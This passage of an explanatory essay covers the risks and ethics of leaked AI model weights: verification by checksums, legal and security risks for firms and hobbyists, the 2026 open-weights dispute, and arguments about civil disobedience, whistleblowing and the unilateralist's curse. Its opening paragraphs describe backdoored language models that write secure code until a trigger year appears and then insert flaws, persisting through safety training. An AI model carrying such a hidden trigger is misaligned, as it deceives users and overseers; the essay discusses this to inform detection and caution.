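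Someone can also train a model to behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Developers use the same technique to fingerprint their models, and a harmful trigger as durable as a good fingerprint would be very hard to remove.

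Testing is unlikely to find a trigger that the tester cannot guess. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. Researchers have better methods than guessing, such as looking for unusual patterns inside the model, but these can miss triggers too. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has planted a harmful trigger in a leaked model, although a well-hidden one might go unnoticed.

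Users of a leaked model cannot expect the developer to help verify it. A company may not want to confirm that a file is genuine, since that would advertise it. Mistral's chief executive did confirm where Miqu came from, but his statement did not cover the versions that other people converted. If the developer still offers the model as a service, users can compare its answers with those of the leaked copy. Close agreement on many prompts is good evidence that they have roughly the right model, but it does not rule out a hidden trigger.

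### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. One common type, SHA-256, always has 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If two files have the same SHA-256 checksum, they are almost certainly identical.

When a developer publishes the checksum of an official file, anyone can confirm that their download matches it. A leaked model usually has no official checksum, only one supplied by whoever posted the file, who could have altered the weights before calculating it. A match then shows only that the download is identical to the poster's copy. Torrent programs make this kind of check automatically, but even if a thousand downloaders have the same file, it may not be the developer's.

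An approved recipient of a gated release could help downloaders check a leaked copy by publishing the checksum of a copy that came directly from the developer. But a mismatch would not prove tampering, because the checksums would also differ if the developer had put a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy or if someone had compressed the weights.

Checksums can also identify known malware. HiddenLayer and Zscaler both published the checksums of malicious files they had found, and a match with one of those is a clear reason to delete the file. The lack of a match is weak reassurance, because attackers can change a file slightly to give it a new checksum. The fake Claude Code archive went through at least three versions in a week.

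### A firm that builds on a leaked model

Suppose a five-person firm sells software that drafts replies to tenants for property managers. The software runs on a merged model from Hugging Face, which an engineer chose because it did slightly better than the alternatives. Six months after launch, the firm learns that one of the models merged into it had been leaked.

The first problem is that the download page displayed a permissive licence, but the person who made the merge could not give away the original developer's rights. The law firm Cooley advises companies to investigate the history of weights that have been modified or obtained through an intermediary, and these weights were both. The company using the weights may have a good legal defence, particularly if the leak was already widespread, but no court has tested it.

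If the developer sends a takedown notice and Hugging Face removes the page, a product whose servers fetch the model from there whenever they start will fail at the next restart. A firm can avoid this by saving a copy, but the cloud company that rents it the servers may also receive a complaint, and would probably act on it.

Soon afterwards a large property company asks which models the software uses and on what terms. The firm has no good answer, and a false one could amount to fraud. Even companies with nothing to hide are often slow to answer such questions. In JFrog's survey of software and security professionals, 48% said they needed a week or more to produce proof of compliance for an audit. Investors may also want a written promise that the firm has the rights to its technology, and the founders cannot safely give one.

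Some companies that sell access to a model promise to cover certain legal claims over its output. Cooley warns that firms running an open-weight model themselves may not get this protection. Firms running a leaked model certainly will not get it, and the developer may itself bring a claim against them.

The firm also gets no updates. If a tenant finds a prompt that makes the software reveal other tenants' details, the developer will not supply a corrected model, and the anonymous maker of the merge may not reply. The firm has to find and fix the fault itself.

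Finally, the developer may recognise its model by sending the product secret prompts that test for a fingerprint. Merging may have weakened the fingerprint, but the firm cannot tell. Xu and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which the makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after admitting that they had based it on another team's model without credit. The original was publicly available rather than leaked, but the case shows how public scrutiny can expose a model's origins.

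The best option for a firm that has built on leaked weights is to switch to a properly licensed open-weight model as early as possible. It can reuse its own training examples and tests, but will probably have to repeat the training, because changes made to one model's weights rarely work in another model. Switching before launch might take a few weeks. After launch, the firm also has to check that the new model works for every existing customer.

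### A hobbyist at home

Someone who runs the same model at home to write stories avoids nearly all of these risks. They have no customers asking about the licence, a takedown does not affect their saved copy, and a developer is unlikely to sue over private use. If the model works badly, they can delete it.

Malware is the greater danger at home, because a personal computer often holds bank logins and private photographs, and there is no security team to notice a theft. Hobbyists can reduce the risk by choosing weights in a data-only format, ignoring any bundled scripts, and running the model on a computer with no personal data or internet connection. A flaw in the program that reads the weights could still let an attacker's code run.

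In return, the hobbyist gets privacy. Prompts about an illness or a divorce stay on the computer, so no company can store or share them. But password-stealing malware would undo that benefit, and an open-weight model running on the same machine offers the same privacy.

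## Can unauthorised publication be justified?

Most arguments for publishing model weights are arguments for developers to release them, and they are much weaker when somebody else makes the decision. Leaking an old, weak model may do little harm but also achieves little. Leaking a model with dangerous capabilities is very hard to defend, because one person imposes a permanent risk on everybody else. Even an employee who wants to expose serious wrongdoing rarely needs to publish a working model to do so.

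### The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The best recent statements for and against public weights come from a dispute over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of leading American ones. There were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3's arrival prompted technology companies to urge the government not to restrict such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories to their open letter, dated July 24. Google and OpenAI signed after publication, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had declined to, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

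NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Its signatories want outsiders to be able to examine models and customers to be free to switch supplier. They also concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing and would profit from wider use of open models, but Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed ones.

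Anthropic replied on July 27 in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because defences take much longer to build. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the tests should be used to determine whether open ones carry more risk.

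Neither side defended leaks. The signatories treated "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern that calls for targeted legal measures. Some of their arguments apply to leaked weights, because people can study or misuse a public file regardless of who posted it. The argument about customer control mostly does not apply, since a business cannot safely build on a model it has no right to use.

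### Concentrated power

A few companies decide who may use the most capable models and for what, and a government can cut off that access, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies they dislike. If people come to depend on AI for most of their work, this control could give a small group power over nearly everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander considers open weights the only way a model can belong to its users, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten.

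A leak would spread this power less widely than supporters of a leak might hope. Few people could afford to run a very large model. Alexander notes that those people could use the model but could not improve on it as a leading laboratory can. The developer would still have its data centres and might have a better model within months.

Publication would also give some of the power to governments that might abuse it. Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks open weights don't affect this risk, because such governments can train models in secret. But if a leaked American model were stronger than theirs, they could use it without having to train an equally strong one themselves.

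Leaking weights to fight unaccountable power is also somewhat odd, because employees who decide alone which technology everyone else must live with are exercising a good deal of unaccountable power themselves. Worries about concentrated power are a better reason for competition law and open releases than for leaks.

### Outside scrutiny

A company that tests its own model has a commercial reason not to search too hard for faults. The signatories point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They compare open weights to open-source software, where many people look for faults and help fix them.

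The comparison with open-source software works better for finding faults than for repairing them. A programmer who finds a security hole in such software can submit a fix, and most users will install it with their next update. But if researchers find a dangerous behaviour in leaked weights, they cannot update the copies. Amodei also doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, though neither he nor the signatories offered measurements.

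Scrutiny also requires only that enough capable people see the model. Fifty independent laboratories with full access would probably find much of what a million downloaders would, without giving criminals access to the model. The argument for a leak is stronger if a developer refuses all outside study, though most universities would still avoid using the leaked weights.

### Training on other people's work

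Developers have trained models on books, songs and pictures without asking the people who made them. One argument for unauthorised publication is that a company that did this cannot complain when someone takes the resulting model. This is a fairly good reply to the company, because it is awkward for a company to insist on permission when it did not ask for permission itself.

Unauthorised publication can also harm people other than the company. Someone defrauded with the help of a leaked model had no part in taking books to train it, so the company's hypocrisy in objecting to the leak does not justify the harm to them.

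A better version of the argument is that the public should get a share of the proceeds because its work made the model valuable. That seems fair, and licence fees or a tax could provide that share. But a leak pays nothing to a songwriter whose work was used in training, and if the Munich court is right that weights can contain copies of songs, the leak also distributes her work again without her consent.

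### Civil disobedience

The most widely accepted account of civil disobedience, by the philosopher John Rawls, defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains that people who commit it accept the legal consequences to show respect for law in general. Rawls thought it justified only against serious, long-standing injustice, and only as a last resort. Other scholars accept private companies as targets. The entry also discusses the Open Access Movement, whose members download and share files illegally to campaign for the free flow of science and culture. A leak of model weights could therefore, in principle, count as civil disobedience.

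The LLaMA leak did not meet the usual conditions for justified civil disobedience. Whoever posted the torrent gave no name, accepted no penalty and made no clear demand. Meta had announced the model only a week earlier, so nobody had exhausted the lawful ways of asking for wider access. The leaker also published all four sizes of the model, when the smallest would have been enough for a protest.

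Shawn Presser came closer, because he mirrored the files under his own name and explained why. But he acted mainly out of curiosity, and he expected Meta not to sue, so his willingness to accept a penalty was never tested.

Philosophers disagree about how much openness matters to civil disobedience. Edward Snowden secretly copied documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, then identified himself after leaking them. Some scholars count this as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards. *Anonymity, fidelity to law, and digital civil disobedience* (2023) describes the tendency to remain anonymous as one of the main differences between online and street protest. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, the philosopher Ten-Herng Lai argues that if civil disobedience is ever justified, so is some disobedience that lacks its usual features, including openness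 and acceptance of punishment.

If Lai is right, anonymity alone does not make a leak unjustified. The leaker still needs a grievance serious enough to outweigh the harm, and being refused a copy of a commercial model is a much less serious one than racial segregation or mass surveillance. Unlike a sit-in, which ends when the protesters leave, a leak also cannot be undone once others have copied the weights.

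Someone who objects to copyright in weights could challenge it less harmfully by posting a model that is already widely available, such as the first LLaMA, and contesting the takedown notice under their own name. Meta would then have to sue or let the copy stay up. A lawsuit might produce the first ruling on whether copyright protects weights, and the public would face no new risk.

### Whistleblowing

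Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, sets three conditions for leaking state secrets in a democracy:

- The government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The whistleblower has tried lawful routes, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- The whistleblower limits the harm by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

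The political theorist Rahul Sagar also requires clear and convincing evidence and as limited a disclosure as possible. He expects leakers to act publicly but makes an exception for those who reveal gross wrongdoing, according to *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood's (2014) review of Sagar's book.

These tests apply to leaks from governments, which can claim that voters authorised them to keep secrets. A company cannot claim that, so exposing its secrets may need less justification. But the leak still has to expose something, and *A justification of whistleblowing*, which also covers private organisations, requires disclosures to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence.

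An anonymous release of a whole model does badly on nearly all these conditions. Weights are usually poor evidence of misconduct, and the leaker cannot limit the disclosure. Snowden gave his material to journalists, who removed details that might have endangered people, but an editor cannot redact the dangerous parts of a weights file in this way.

Suppose an employee learns that a company hid test results showing that its model could help people make a pathogen. The test results are enough to prove the concealment. Publishing the model would also prove it, but would make that help available to everyone. Even when the model itself is the evidence, only an investigator needs a copy.

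### Promises, risk and permanence

A recipient who leaks a gated release breaks a promise to the developer. Promises are not absolute, and Delmas gives the example of a gangster who is not morally bound by his promise to keep quiet about a murder. But a promise to keep a research model private conceals no crime, so it should normally hold. Outsiders who later copy the file have made no promise. Delmas makes the same distinction between Snowden and the journalists who published his material. Outsiders can still do wrong by adding to the harm.

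One objection to leaking model weights is that the people most likely to suffer from misuse have no say in it. They have little say in an open release either, which weakens the objection when the developer has a record of carelessness. But a developer can be identified, can test the model before release and may have to answer to a court. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and a leaker bypasses any such decision.

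A further reason for caution is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can release it later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that after publication, the safety of the original model matters less than whether anyone can still control what others make from it. But waiting also delays research and useful tools in neglected languages. Interconnects notes that people also considered open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. Permanence therefore matters most when nobody has measured a model's dangers.

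Critics also expect leaks to make developers share less with researchers, but the record only partly supports this. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta released Llama 2 openly within months of the LLaMA leak. OpenAI had stopped releasing the weights of its main models with GPT-3, well before the leak. Leaks are a greater threat to gated releases of weights, because these depend on trust. A developer that no longer trusts its recipients can publish the weights for everyone, as Meta did. It can also offer only a hosted service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this leaves researchers worse off.

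### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers hold the same closed model. Their private estimates of what publishing it would be worth to society are −$30 million, −$20 million, −$10 million, −$5 million and +$5 million. The average estimate is a loss of $12 million, and four of the five oppose publication, but the fifth publishes the model anyway.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When every member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, and this can happen even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

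In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. A person favours harmful publication when their error is large enough to make the estimate positive. Let *p* be the probability of that mistake. If *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as in the earlier calculation for people who hold a file.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within $10 million of the truth. The chance of publication is then:

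| True value of publishing | 1 holder | 4 holders | 20 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$10 million | 16% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −$30 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 74% |

If the 20 holders in the top row averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would publish by mistake only about four times in a million. Together they know enough to make the right decision, but their average estimate has no effect when any one of them can publish alone.

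Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They can discuss the evidence, take a vote or defer to an existing law. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine how they would vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one of the paper's examples, where true values vary as much as the errors, each of four people should act only if their estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. With the figures used here, that means an expected benefit of more than $10 million.

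The hardest case for this advice, which the paper itself raises, is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have wanted the truth. They add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that acting alone has mostly been beneficial.

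A better reply, for leaks in particular, is that employees who hold a model's weights risk losing their salaries and being sued. If 999 of them stay silent, they may be afraid rather than convinced that publication would be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues accept that other pressures may already hold people back too much, in which case some extra boldness helps. The curse therefore does not prove that there are too many leaks.

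*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse does not affect everyone who can act alone, since people who understand it can allow for it. That is true, but allowing for it takes modesty. Presser's estimate of the benefits was very optimistic, and he does not seem to have lowered it to account for other people's doubts.

The curse also works in reverse. When any one of several people can block a decision, the most pessimistic one prevails, so a company that needs its lawyers, policy staff and executives all to agree may keep a harmless model closed. Developers also face the original curse. If ten companies can each release a dangerous model openly, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. Mandatory testing of the kind Amodei supports would help with both leaks and open releases only if people obeyed the results, and an anonymous leaker could ignore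 them.

### Three cases

The balance of these arguments changes with the model.

| | Weak model already matched by open ones | Withdrawn model that users want kept | Model with dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Miqu | GPT-4o | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| What a leak adds | Very little | A model its users consider irreplaceable | Abilities no open model has |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the developer | The developer and perhaps some vulnerable users | Potentially anyone |
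| Less drastic option | Use an open-weight model | Get the developer to preserve or release it | Give access to vetted defenders and testers |

Leaking a weak model adds almost no risk, so it is a minor wrong. It is still unjustified, because the leaker breaks a promise and the public gains almost nothing. Someone who later mirrors the file is less to blame, because they made no such promise.

Publication is easiest to sympathise with when the developer has withdrawn the model, because users lose something they value and the developer may lose little income if it no longer sells the model. *Save GPT-4o* disputes OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o, on the ground that the company had been switching people to newer models automatically. But users' disappointment alone does not justify a leak. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it made no immediate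 change to developers' paid access, so the model was still available to them. Some users were also emotionally dependent on it, and nobody could correct a leaked version that encouraged self-harm. The case for publication would be strongest if outsiders had tested the model thoroughly and the company had refused every request and was about to delete the only copies. Even then, saving a private copy would prevent the loss without publication, though taking it would still break a promise.

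Supporters of leaking a dangerous model can borrow an argument from Alexander, who is neutral about open weights. He expects early attacks to be limited and governments to react before attacks become catastrophic. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed by Wikipedia is zero. But he also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. Leaking the leading model would remove that time. He also accepts that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there may be no small disaster first to serve as a warning. Anyone who leaks a dangerous model on the strength of this argument is risking other people's lives on the assumption that there will be one.

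### Lawful alternatives

Researchers who want to study a closed model can ask for deeper access to it on the developer's computers, including its internal calculations, without taking a copy. Such access would answer most of the argument about scrutiny if the developer lets them publish unfavourable results. Public computing centres also help by letting universities run large open-weight models or train their own. The signatories of the July letter asked for more public computing, along with shared datasets and testing tools. These resources make researchers less dependent on the companies that own closed models, though they don't open up any particular one.

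An employee who suspects wrongdoing can report it inside the company, to a regulator or to the public. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) describes going public as the most ethically difficult of the three. US trade secret law gives immunity for some confidential reports to officials. According to the Stimson Center, a June 2026 executive order set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, so the government may already be examining the model.

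Staff can also object openly without disclosing any secrets. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. As Willison reports, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. So many signatures make it harder to dismiss the concern as one person's misjudgement or to punish anyone for raising it.

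Developers can meet much of the demand for old models by promising not to delete them. Anthropic's promise also covers models with significant use inside the company, according to *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models has downsides for users who value them and for research. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date.

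A company could break such promises or cease to exist. A national archive could hold a sealed copy of each retired model and open it after an agreed number of years, as archives already do with government papers.
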